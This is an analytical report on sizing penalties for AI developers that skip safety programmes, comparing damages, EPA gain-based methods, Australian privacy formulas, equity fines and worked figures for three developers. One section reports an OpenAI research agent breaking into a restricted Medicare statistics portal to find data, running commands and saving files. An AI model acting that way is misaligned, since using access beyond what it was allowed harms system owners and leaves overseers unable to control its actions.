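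Contracts can shift losses to customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and a Georgia judge let most of the case proceed. The AI LEAD Act would make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, and the European directive doesn't let companies contract out of liability to injured people. A contract also can't bind people who didn't sign it.

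A developer can also settle in private. Suppose ten victims each have a $5 million claim, and the first obtains internal tests that would raise the others' chance of winning from 30% to 80%. Keeping the tests secret saves the developer an expected $22.5 million on the other nine claims. It could pay the first victim $15 million, three times the value of the claim, for their silence and still save money. Its total expected payment would then be less than the harm it caused.

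The cheapest way for a developer to avoid paying damages is not to test for dangers, because a test that finds one creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Courts can hold the developer responsible for what it should have known, but they then have to work out what a test would have shown. Strict liability removes the need to prove what the developer knew, but it doesn't help victims who never learn that an AI system harmed them.

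### A serious breach with little damage

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 came to light because the company looked. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), an internal research agent was searching for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It struggled to find the published figures, so it broke into a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, where it ran commands and saved files.

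OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It notified the responsible agency on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency noticed the email a day later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email as reporting no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records, but says the agent did obtain credentials.

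The government responded to the breach by setting up a task force and ordering a rapid review, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Yet the measurable damage appears to be little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. If that cost were A$3 million, full compensation would be A$3 million, and the patients would have no losses to claim. The delay of nearly three months would increase compensation only if it had made the damage worse. Some Australian laws with a statutory penalty formula don't depend on proof of damage.

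In theory, a developer that expects to pay in full for every real disaster already has enough reason to prevent the behaviour that leads to one, and charging for near misses as well would count the same risk twice. Low damages for near misses become a problem when the developer couldn't pay for the disaster, or when victims couldn't prove who caused it. Weil's formula is meant for those cases. A court could attach a much larger award to the A$3 million, a small compensable loss, if Australian law allowed it and somebody could estimate how much danger the breach had revealed.

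## Gain from the violation, and laws that combine several bases

A gain-based penalty takes away what a developer saved or earned by breaking the law. Unlike damages, it can apply when a developer skips a safety programme, even if nobody is hurt. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based civil penalties on gain since 1978, so its methods show how the calculation works in practice.

According to *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage Economic Benefit Advisory Panel* (2005), written by a panel of economists for the EPA Science Advisory Board, gain is the right base for a law that aims to stop every violation, and harm is the right base for a law that aims to stop only violations that do more harm than good. The state AI laws seem to aim to stop every violation, since they don't excuse a developer from a duty that costs more than the harm it prevents.

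### How the EPA calculates the gain

A factory can gain from breaking a pollution rule by delaying a cost or by avoiding it altogether. If it installs a filter two years late, it still pays for the filter but can invest the money in the meantime. If it never hires anyone to maintain the filter, it saves the wages permanently. EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) explains how the agency values both kinds of gain with BEN, a computer model it introduced in 1984. Staff use BEN mainly to negotiate settlements, but in court the agency relies on an expert witness.

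The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate what compliance would have cost on time, and what the violator later spent on it.
2. Adjust both for inflation and tax. Compliance costs usually reduce a company's tax bill, so skipping them saves less than the full price.
3. Discount both to the date the violation began, and subtract one from the other.
4. Add the return the violator could have earned on that sum until the day it pays the penalty.

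Let C be the after-tax cost of complying on time, L the after-tax cost of complying m years late, r the yearly rate of return, and n the number of years from the start of the violation to the penalty. Leaving inflation aside, the gain is:

(C − L/(1 + r)<sup>m</sup>) × (1 + r)<sup>n</sup>

The table applies this to the $50 million safety programme, with a 25% tax rate, a 10% return and a penalty paid after two years.

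| Step | Programme never run | Programme run a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying on time, after tax | $37.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Later spending, discounted to the start | None | $34.1 million |
| Gain when the violation began | $37.5 million | $3.4 million |
| Gain when the developer pays | $45.4 million | $4.1 million |

The current version of BEN requires the cost of compliance, the year of that estimate, and the dates of the violation, compliance and payment, according to EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* page. A regulator could probably find most of these inputs. For an AI developer, the cost might come from its own budget or from what outside testers charge.

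A penalty based only on gain can be too low for the risk involved. In the second column, a developer that releases a model and tests it a year later gains only $4.1 million in saved costs, although the public bore the risk all year. The EPA deals with such cases by adding an amount for gravity, meant to leave a violator worse off than a company that complied. Staff rank violations by their actual or possible harm and by how important the rule is, and assign a sum to each rank. They then adjust the total for wilfulness, cooperation, past violations and ability to pay.

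The Science Advisory Board found that the EPA's policy did not account for the probability of detection. If the developer that never ran the programme had a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost of a $45.4 million penalty would be $9.1 million. The gravity amount would have to add about $182 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

Regulators can estimate the detection probability with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams audit the same developers independently and find 20 violations each, of which four are the same. Each team found a fifth of the violations the other found, so one audit has roughly a 0.2 chance of finding any given violation, and there are probably about 100 violations in all. The estimated detection probability will be too high if both teams miss the same well-hidden violations.

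### The value of releasing early

BEN assumes that a company would have had the same revenue if it had complied. That assumption fails when skipping safety work brings a release forward. The EPA asked for comments on building a second model for gains of this kind, but agreed with the general view that no single model could handle them. The agency calculates these gains case by case.

The Science Advisory Board recommends asking how much the violation raised the company's profits. Its example is a company that starts operating six months before it gets a permit, in a market where sales take a year to reach their full level. The head start affects sales even after the company gets the permit.

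Suppose the AI developer releases 90 days earlier by skipping the programme, and its daily profit then rises evenly from zero to $2 million over 180 days and stays there. The developer earns $45 million in the first 90 days. But until day 270, its daily profit is higher than it would have been with the later release, and the whole gain is $180 million. A regulator that counted only the first 90 days would miss three quarters of it.

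Even the $180 million assumes that the developer's market share ends up the same. If early release won customers who never left, the gain could be many times larger, but the Board thought that claims of a permanent change in market share would probably be too speculative for a court to accept. In a race between developers, a lasting gain in market share may be most of what the violation is worth.

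A release can also earn less than the developer expected. The Board describes a company that illegally builds on a wetland and then makes no profit. A penalty based on what it earned would be zero, even though the company broke the law because it expected to make money. The regulator could estimate the expected gain from the company's business plan, and an AI developer's launch forecasts could be used the same way. The panel couldn't agree on a general rule for choosing between expected and actual gains, but it warned officials against simply picking the larger.

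### Whether environmental penalties improve compliance

Fines seem to deter polluters. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. One additional fine cut the rate of water pollution violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they learned the regulator was willing to punish. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did.

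The data came from the mills' own monthly reports, so misreporting is a concern. But Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, and employees who falsified a report could go to prison.

Fewer reported violations also seem to reflect less water and air pollution. Gray and Shimshack's 2011 review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concludes that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack agree that the effects are important but add that deterrence can't fully explain how companies behave.

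The way a regulator distributes fines matters too. The EPA watches repeat air polluters more closely and fines them more. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, the same fines would leave pollution damage 164% higher, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage constant.

None of these findings compares gain with another base, so they support fines in general more than they support the EPA's formula. They also concern violations that show up in regular measurements. A late incident report is similarly easy to detect, but a regulator may never learn that a developer cut a safety test short. The effect on other mills is more encouraging for AI, since frontier developers are few and would notice a fine on a rival.

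### Twice the gain or twice the loss

US federal criminal law uses both gain and harm to set the maximum fine. If a crime brings a financial gain or causes someone a financial loss, a court can fine the offender up to twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greater, even if the statute for that crime names a lower maximum. For cartels, the limit is the greatest of $100 million, twice the gain and twice the loss, according to Bageri and colleagues.

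Setting a penalty at a multiple of the gain makes up for a low chance of detection only if the multiple is large enough. A penalty of twice the gain deters violations if the chance of being penalized is at least one half, and a penalty of three times the gain does so if the chance is at least one third. Neither is enough when the chance is one fifth.

Boeing's 2021 settlement over the 737 MAX shows how prosecutors can base a penalty on the money a company saved by skipping safety work. Boeing had deceived regulators about a flight control system involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. Prosecutors set the criminal penalty at $243.6 million, the amount Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. The settlement also provided $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families, which suggests that the harm far exceeded the gain.

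Proving the gain or loss can be hard. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. Prosecutors met that standard against AU Optronics, a screen maker, when a jury found that a cartel had gained at least $500 million. But a court can't base the fine on gain or loss if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. A developer with tangled accounts could therefore face only the lower maximum in the statute.

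The rule covers only crimes, so it doesn't affect the civil penalties in the state AI laws. It would probably apply to the FRONTIER Act's crime of wilfully violating an emergency order. If a developer earned $180 million by keeping a suspended model in service, the maximum fine could be $360 million instead of the bill's $1 million.

### Australia's three-part formula

Australia combines a fixed sum, gain and revenue in one penalty clause. In December 2022 it raised the maximum penalty for serious or repeated breaches of privacy from A$2.22 million. Abbott and Pulham, in *New Privacy Enforcement Act Commences in Australia*, set out the new maximum for companies as the greatest of:

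- A$50 million
- three times the benefit from the violation, if the court can determine it
- 30% of the company's adjusted turnover, if the court can't determine the benefit

Parliament had put the same formula into competition and consumer law a month earlier. The conditions are easy to miss. For example, the Parliament of Australia's summary of the privacy bill lists the three amounts but not the conditions.

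The benefit includes whatever related companies gained, so a developer can't reduce it by moving the profit to a sister company. Adjusted turnover covers only domestic sales, according to Ashurst, and counts them over 12 months or the whole length of the violation, whichever is longer. A developer with A$1 billion a year in Australian sales would face a turnover-based maximum of A$300 million for a violation of a year or less and A$900 million for one that lasted three years. The EU's AI Act uses one year's turnover but counts sales worldwide.

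The first penalty under the Privacy Act came in 2025, against Australian Clinical Labs over a data breach. The old maximum of A$2.2 million per violation still applied (Hall & Wilcox, *Privacy penalties*), but the judge found a separate violation for each of the 223,000 people affected (DLA Piper, 2025). The theoretical maximum was therefore about A$490 billion, and the company paid A$5.8 million. Under the new maximum of A$50 million, the same count would allow a penalty above A$11 trillion. When the maximum is this high, the base hardly limits the penalty, and the judge sets it at whatever amount seems suitable.

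### "Greater of", "lesser of" and fallbacks

The order in which a law combines its bases affects what a company tries to prove or hide. The table applies the Australian formula to four invented developers, each with a single violation lasting less than a year.

| Developer | Benefit | Adjusted turnover | Maximum if the court can determine the benefit | Maximum if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | A$2 million | A$10 million | A$50 million | A$50 million |
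| Laboratory with few sales | A$50 million | A$10 million | A$150 million | A$50 million |
| Large developer that saved testing costs | A$50 million | A$1 billion | A$150 million | A$300 million |
| Large developer that also released early | A$230 million | A$1 billion | A$690 million | A$300 million |

Setting the maximum penalty at the greatest of these amounts prevents companies from avoiding it in ways that would work if the law used only one base. The laboratory has almost no turnover, but it still faces a maximum of A$150 million because of what it saved. A company that hides its benefit still faces the limit based on turnover, and no company's maximum can fall below A$50 million.

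The fallback to turnover gives the large developer that only saved testing costs a reason to disclose its records, because proving its benefit halves its maximum penalty. The developer that also released early would rather leave the court unable to calculate its benefit. Where turnover sets the fallback maximum, a company whose benefit is more than a tenth of its adjusted turnover gains if the court cannot calculate that benefit. A legislature could remove this advantage by letting the court use the regulator's estimate if the company's records are inadequate.

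A simple "greater of" rule, which always counts turnover, would set the third developer's maximum at A$300 million no matter what it proved. The court would have less to decide, but the developer would no longer have a reason to disclose how much it saved.

Choosing the larger figure also tends to overstate the penalty when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the right penalty is $250 million, and a gain-based and a harm-based estimate are each equally likely to be $125 million or $375 million. Either estimate alone averages $250 million. If their errors are independent, the larger of the two averages about $313 million and the smaller about $188 million. The excess matters most to developers that might be penalised by mistake. A fixed minimum for the cap can also be harsh on small firms, and for the start-up in the table it is five times yearly sales.

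A "lesser of" rule benefits a violator whenever one of the bases is small. A commenter proposed that the EPA limit penalties to the smaller of the violator's gain and the environmental damage. The agency rejected the proposal because a company could break the law whenever it expected to gain more than the measurable damage, and because the rule would be unfair to companies that had complied. It also considered damage too hard to measure in most cases. Under such a rule, a developer that saved $50 million would pay very little if it caused little measurable damage, as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare breach.

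The EPA replied to the efficiency argument that regulators should weigh social costs when they write a regulation, not when they punish one company for breaking it. That works if the regulation was sensible. If a new AI rule turned out to be wasteful, a gain-based penalty would still enforce it.

### What Australia plans for AI

Australia has not yet chosen a base for its AI penalties. On 10 November 2026, its government announced a safety regulator for frontier AI in response to the Medicare breach. The regulator could "enforce significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The duties would include risk assessments and continuing disclosures about safety frameworks (White,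 *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*), and would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

Criminal penalties are also possible. A government review suggested an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by models they developed. It also recommended considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Ministers accepted the recommendations, but that commits them only to considering these options.

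A social media bill is the most likely guide to the size of Australia's AI penalties. In The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), the AI and national security expert Olivia Shen points to the proposed digital duty of care, which would fine platforms up to A$109.2 million for failing to protect users. Shen expects criticism if AI penalties are lower, but worries that much higher ones could put off investors. Australia is also a small market that developers could leave. The government has already declined to base social media fines on worldwide revenue.

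For a developer with A$75 billion in annual worldwide revenue, A$109.2 million is about 13 hours of sales. Australia's privacy formula might suit AI better, because a penalty of three times the benefit can exceed any fixed sum without being based on foreign sales. The regulator would still have to prove how much the developer gained by releasing early.

### Fines paid in shares

Some developers have little cash or revenue but a very high market value, because investors expect large profits later. In "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick" (1981), the law professor John Coffee proposed a penalty that could draw on this value, called an equity fine. A convicted company would issue new shares to a public fund for crime victims, which could sell them. The shares would be worth as much as the cash fine needed to deter the crime.

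Coffee was trying to solve what he called the deterrence trap. If a crime is hard to detect, the fine needed to deter it may be more than the company can pay in cash, and trying to collect it could put workers out of their jobs and leave creditors unpaid. An equity fine instead puts the loss on shareholders and on managers who own shares or options.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has 100 million shares at $200 each and $100 million in cash. It can't pay a $250 million fine from its cash. If V is the company's value, N the existing number of shares and F the fine, the number of new shares is:

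NF/(V − F)

That comes to about 1.27 million shares. The company is still worth $20 billion, now divided among about 101.27 million shares, so each is worth $197.50. The fund's shares are worth $250 million. A founder with 10 million shares loses $25 million, and the company keeps all its cash for wages, computing and safety work.

A law could also base the fine on market value, however the company pays it. Market value reflects expected future profits, so it would capture some of what a developer hopes to gain by winning a race. The laboratory with €10 million in turnover might be worth €10 billion, and 3% of that is €300 million, compared with the AI Act's €15 million. Developers would also have trouble shrinking this base, because a lower valuation means raising less money from investors.

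One objection is that a healthy company doesn't need an equity fine, since it can sell new shares and pay in cash, which dilutes shareholders just as much. Coffee's proposal helps most when investors won't buy the shares in time, but the company's value may also be falling then. If an accident cut the developer's value from $20 billion to $1 billion, the same $250 million fine would take a quarter of the company. An equity fine also can't collect more than the company is worth, so it reduces the judgment-proof problem without removing it.

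Companies whose shares don't trade publicly are harder to value. The price from the last funding round may be a year old and may apply only to shares with special rights. A laboratory owned by a technology group has no market price of its own, and a charity has no shares.

A state that held shares would also profit from the company it regulates. It could avoid much of this conflict of interest by taking non-voting shares and selling them quickly, though a large sale might lower the price. Ordinary shareholders, including employees, would lose money over decisions they didn't make. A cash fine also reduces the value of their shares, but an equity fine makes the loss more visible, and Coffee hoped this would lead them to demand better controls.

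### Different bases for different breaches

A single law can use more than one base. The Science Advisory Board suggested that the EPA base penalties on harm where it could measure harm at a reasonable cost, and otherwise on the violator's gain or a default sum for each type of offence. In every case, the EPA would divide the amount by the probability of detection. For breaches of safety rules, the Board preferred expected harm to actual harm, because whether an accident happens depends partly on luck.

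Australia's privacy law already varies the base with the seriousness of the breach. Since December 2024, it has set fixed maximums of A$330,000 for companies' administrative failings, such as a deficient privacy policy, and A$3.3 million for breaches that aren't serious. The three-part formula applies only to serious breaches.

An AI law could similarly charge a fixed sum for each day a report is late, and the largest of several scaled amounts for releasing a model without required safety work. Expensive disputes over gain or expected harm would then arise only in cases with enough at stake to justify them.

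Such a law would need a clear boundary between reporting violations and unsafe releases. Suppose a developer leaves a failed safety test out of its published report and releases the model. At $10,000 a day, 90 days of incomplete reporting would cost $900,000, while the penalty for an unsafe release might be $250 million. The developer would call it a reporting error. The law should therefore treat knowingly false or incomplete safety reports as seriously as unsafe releases. Otherwise, developers that skip a test could hide that for a much smaller penalty.

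## One violation priced under each base

Suppose three real developers each skip the $50 million safety programme for a year. Anthropic depends on its Claude models for revenue. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, which gets about half its revenue from search. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing. The violation is hypothetical, but the financial figures are the latest available for each company.

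### What each developer earns, spends and owns

Anthropic published its accounts in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering. Sacra, a research firm, gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.585 billion for 2025 and $33.242 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion.

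Both years matter because the EU's cap probably depends on revenue in the year before the decision. The cap would use 2025 revenue for a fine imposed in December 2026, but 2026 revenue for one imposed a month later.

Training costs are less certain. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on final training runs at 9.6% for OpenAI and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If Anthropic's share were a tenth, its final runs would have cost $410 million. That figure covers every model it finished in the year, so it overstates the cost of any single one.

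Alphabet's revenue was $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 25% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was therefore about $102 billion, which suggests roughly $400 billion for that whole year. Four quarters at the latest rate would come to $510 billion.

DeepMind's own spending has to be inferred. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the $16.76 billion that Alphabet spent in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, and tentatively assumes that half went on computing. That would be $8.4 billion, close to the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on research computing that year. A tenth of $8.4 billion is $840 million.

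Safe Superintelligence has no revenue and had raised $7 billion before a July 2026 deal with the chip maker Nvidia that press reports valued at another $5 billion (智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026)). Its computing costs aren't public, so they have to be guessed from its fundraising. A generous guess would be that it had spent all $7 billion on research computing and a tenth of that, $700 million, on one final run.

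| | Anthropic | Alphabet | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.585 billion | About $400 billion | None |
| Revenue, 2026 (estimate) | $50.2 billion | $510 billion | None |
| Research computing | $4.1 billion (2025) | $8.4 billion (2025, rough estimate) | $7 billion (since founding, generous guess) |
| Final training runs, at a tenth | $410 million | $840 million | $700 million |

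All three could probably pay for the $2 billion accident in the example. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Alphabet's net income for the third quarter was $26.47 billion, so a week's profit would cover it. Safe Superintelligence probably still has $2 billion of what it raised, especially if the Nvidia money came in cash, but nobody outside the company knows.

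### The penalties compared

This comparison assumes every law requires the programme, counts the year without it as one violation, and imposes the maximum penalty. The break-even detection probability is $50 million divided by the penalty. If it is above 1, the penalty is too small to deter the violation even if detection is certain.

- **Fixed sum.** $50 million ÷ $1 million = 50, so no detection probability is high enough.
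- **Daily sum.** 365 × $1 million = $365 million, and $50 million ÷ $365 million = 0.14.
- **Revenue.** For Anthropic, 3% of $4.585 billion is $138 million and 3% of $50.2 billion is $1.5 billion. For Alphabet, the figures are $12 billion and $15.3 billion. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so its cap is the AI Act's €15 million, or about $17.5 million.
- **Compute cost.** 10% of the final training runs is $41 million for Anthropic, $84 million for Alphabet and $70 million for Safe Superintelligence.
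- **Gain.** 3 × $50 million = $150 million, and $50 million ÷ $150 million = 0.33.
- **Damages.** Compensation is $2 billion, but only if the accident happens. Skipping the programme adds 5% × $2 billion = $100 million to expected damages if victims always win, so the break-even chance of their winning is 0.50.

In the table, the number in brackets is the break-even probability. A tick marks each penalty of at least $250 million, the minimum that deters at a probability of 0.2.

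| Penalty | Status | Anthropic | Alphabet | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Legal maximum in California | $1 million (never) | $1 million (never) | None |
| $1 million a day for a year | Hypothetical: federal bill | $365 million (0.14) ✓ | $365 million (0.14) ✓ | $365 million (0.14) ✓ |
| 3% of 2025 revenue | Legal maximum in the EU | $138 million (0.36) | $12 billion (0.004) ✓ | $17.5 million (never) |
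| 3% of 2026 revenue | Legal maximum in the EU from January 2027 | $1.5 billion (0.03) ✓ | $15.3 billion (0.003) ✓ | $17.5 million (never) |
| 10% of training compute cost | Hypothetical: vetoed in California | $41 million (never) | $84 million (0.60) | $70 million (0.71) |
| Three times the saving | Hypothetical for AI | $150 million (0.33) | $150 million (0.33) | $150 million (0.33) |
| Damages after the accident | Existing law, with no fixed maximum | $2 billion (0.50) | $2 billion (0.50) | $2 billion (0.50) |

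Of the penalties already in law, only the European one deters anyone at 0.2, and whether it deters Anthropic depends on the date. The cap on Anthropic's fine rises about elevenfold in January 2027. A 3% fine reaches $250 million at about $8.3 billion of revenue, which Anthropic passed during the first half of 2026.

Safe Superintelligence is below California's revenue threshold, and the AI Act may not reach it until it puts a model on the market. That could be soon, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a product might be close. The only penalty that deters the company at 0.2 comes from the FRONTIER Act, which Congress hasn't passed. Even that entry is optimistic, because the bill would cover the company only if it had trained a large enough model, and would then put it in the lowest tier.

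The daily penalty also takes 250 days to reach $250 million, so a developer that skipped the programme for six months would owe about $183 million and come out ahead on average.

The compute row depends on the roughest estimates, but better ones would probably not change it. At 10%, the fine reaches $250 million only when training costs $2.5 billion. If final runs took 22.6% of research computing, as at MiniMax, the fines would be $93 million, $190 million and $158 million. Anthropic's more recent spending also gives a fine below $250 million. Its compute and infrastructure expense, including the cost of serving customers, was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)). If that rate held for a year, and all of the spending counted as research, a tenth of it for final runs would be $1.8 billion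 and the fine would be $179 million.

Alphabet could come closer because it uses its own chips, which Epoch AI thinks may cost it less than half of what others pay to rent Nvidia's. SB 1047 would have used market prices, which could double the $84 million to about $170 million. Alphabet's fine would exceed $250 million only with both market prices and MiniMax's share.

A fine based on compute cost may come to deter Safe Superintelligence as the company grows. Its deal with Nvidia should let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). If that raised the cost of a final training run from $250 million to $2.5 billion, a 10% fine would be just large enough to deter it, while the European cap would still be €15 million.

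### When the accident is larger than $2 billion

Damages look the same for all three companies because each can pay them in full. In a larger accident, Anthropic's cash balance could be a poor guide to what victims would receive. Rijo reports that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counts $630 billion of such contracts in the original filing, of which 70%, or $441 billion, can't be cancelled.

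Suppose an accident did $200 billion of damage and bankrupted the company, and victims ranked equally with the suppliers of computing power. If the suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, victims would hold 31% of the claims. They would get about $38 billion, or 19 cents per dollar of damage, from the $122 billion that Tully gives for the company's cash and short-term investments.

That calculation is pessimistic, because the suppliers could rent the capacity to somebody else, which would reduce their claims, and the business would be worth something to a buyer. But a court or insurer estimating how much Anthropic could pay would have to consider those contracts as well as its cash.

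The shortfall hardly matters for deterring this violation. If skipping the programme added 5 points to the risk of a $200 billion accident, even $38 billion in damages would add $1.9 billion to expected liability, 38 times the saving.

### Releasing two months earlier

Suppose the programme would also have delayed a release by two months, and that the developer could never have recovered the lost profit. Suppose too that the new model raises revenue by 10% during those two months. The 10% is a guess, but a plausible one for a company whose revenue grew 47% in the latest quarter.

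Anthropic's revenue over two months at its third-quarter rate is $11.3 billion, and 10% of that is $1.13 billion. Computing cost about 48% of revenue in the second quarter (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). Counting the remaining 52% as profit, the extra profit on the $1.13 billion is $588 million, bringing the total gain to $638 million.

For Alphabet, Google Cloud, which sells the company's models to businesses, is a better guide than total revenue, because a new model won't immediately raise search advertising by a tenth. Google Cloud had operating income of $11.12 billion in the third quarter, or $7.41 billion over two months. If the new model adds 10% to that, the extra profit is $741 million and the gain is $791 million.

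Safe Superintelligence has no sales to bring forward, so its gain under this method stays at $50 million. The table shows only the break-even probabilities. The gain-based penalty is now three times the whole gain, assuming the regulator can prove that gain.

| Penalty | Anthropic (gain of $638 million) | Alphabet (gain of $791 million) | Safe Superintelligence (gain of $50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
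| $1 million | Never | Never | No penalty |
| $1 million a day for a year | Never | Never | 0.14 ✓ |
| 3% of 2025 revenue | Never | 0.07 ✓ | Never |
| 3% of 2026 revenue | 0.42 | 0.05 ✓ | Never |
| 10% of training compute cost | Never | Never | 0.71 |
| Three times the whole gain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Damages after the accident | Never | Never | 0.50 |

At a probability of 0.2, none of the penalties now deters Anthropic. The largest European fine, $1.5 billion, has an expected cost of about $301 million, less than half the gain. To deter the violation, the fine would have to be about 6.4% of revenue instead of 3%, or the daily penalty would have to run for almost nine years.

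A larger company pays a larger revenue-based fine, but it also earns more from two months' head start, so to a first approximation its size cancels out. With steady revenue, two months of 10% extra sales at a 52% margin are worth:

2/12 × 10% × 52% = 0.87% of a year's revenue

A 3% fine offsets the gain only if the probability of detection is at least 0.87/3, or 0.29, whether the company earns $5 billion or $500 billion. Anthropic's threshold is higher because its revenue is growing so quickly that the year's total lags behind the latest quarter's pace. Alphabet's is much lower because the fine is based on all its revenue, while the gain comes only from the part that depends on new models.

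The result for Anthropic is sensitive to the 10% guess. At a detection probability of 0.2, skipping the programme is profitable if the early release raises revenue by more than about 4.3% for two months. If the increase is only 2%, the gain is about $168 million and the fine is easily large enough to deter. For Alphabet, skipping the programme is profitable only if the early release raises Google Cloud's profit by more than about 41%.

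The column for Safe Superintelligence is unchanged only because its gain is measured by revenue. Investors valued the company at about $30 billion in 2025, and they are paying for the chance that it reaches its goal first. If finishing two months earlier added 1% to that value, the gain would be $350 million. The daily penalty would then need a detection probability of 0.96 to offset that gain, and damages for the $2 billion accident would never be enough.

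### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table uses the simple $50 million gain again and covers the penalties that passed the test at a detection probability of 0.2, with 2026 revenue. The third column lowers that probability to 0.1. The fourth keeps it at 0.2 but assumes a penalty of a twentieth of the maximum, roughly the level of X's largest fine measured against SpaceX's revenue. The last column assumes the company has separated its development from its sales.

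| Penalty | Original assumptions | Detection probability of 0.1 | A twentieth of the maximum | Development separated from sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for a year | Deters | Fails | Fails | Deters, if the company can pay |
| 3% of revenue, Anthropic | Deters | Deters | Fails | Just deters |
| 3% of revenue, Alphabet | Deters | Deters | Deters | May fail |

Halving the detection probability raises the required penalty to $500 million. The daily sum is then too small, and none of the penalties deters Safe Superintelligence. The European fine still deters Anthropic down to a probability of about 0.03 and Alphabet down to 0.003. Raising the probability to 0.5 helps the weaker bases more. The tripled saving then deters all three companies, and a fine on Anthropic's 2025 revenue is also large enough. Damages just break even if victims also win half the time. The $1 million fixed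 sum is too small at any probability, even with the New York and Illinois maximums added.

The share of the maximum that authorities impose matters more for Anthropic than the detection probability. A fine of a twentieth of Anthropic's cap would deter only if the chance of paying it were about two thirds. The Commission would have to impose about a sixth of that cap to reach $250 million, compared with a sixtieth of the cap for Alphabet. To reach the same amount under the federal bill, a court would have to impose more than two thirds of the maximum.

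If the Commission borrowed the method that data protection authorities use, a fine for a violation of medium seriousness would start at 10% to 20% of the cap. For Anthropic, that is $151 million to $301 million, and whether the fine deters would depend on where in that range it started. A fine for a violation of high seriousness would start at $301 million or more, which is large enough to deter before any discount.

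The main risk to the figures in Alphabet's row is that a court could count only the turnover of the company that provides the model. The fine would then depend on which company that is. Google Cloud's revenue of $30.71 billion a quarter would allow a fine of $3.7 billion, while a research subsidiary with no revenue of its own would face the same €15 million as Safe Superintelligence.

Anthropic has no parent company, but its revenue depends partly on how it accounts for sales through cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, it books the full price when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude and treats their share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models. If Anthropic sold everything through partners and booked 20%, its 2026 revenue would be about $10 billion instead of $50.2 billion. The cap would fall to $301 million, which would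 still deter at 0.2, but only if the Commission set the fine at or near the maximum.

Using a separate subsidiary doesn't change the amount owed under the daily penalty, the tripled saving or damages, but one with few assets might not be able to pay any of them.
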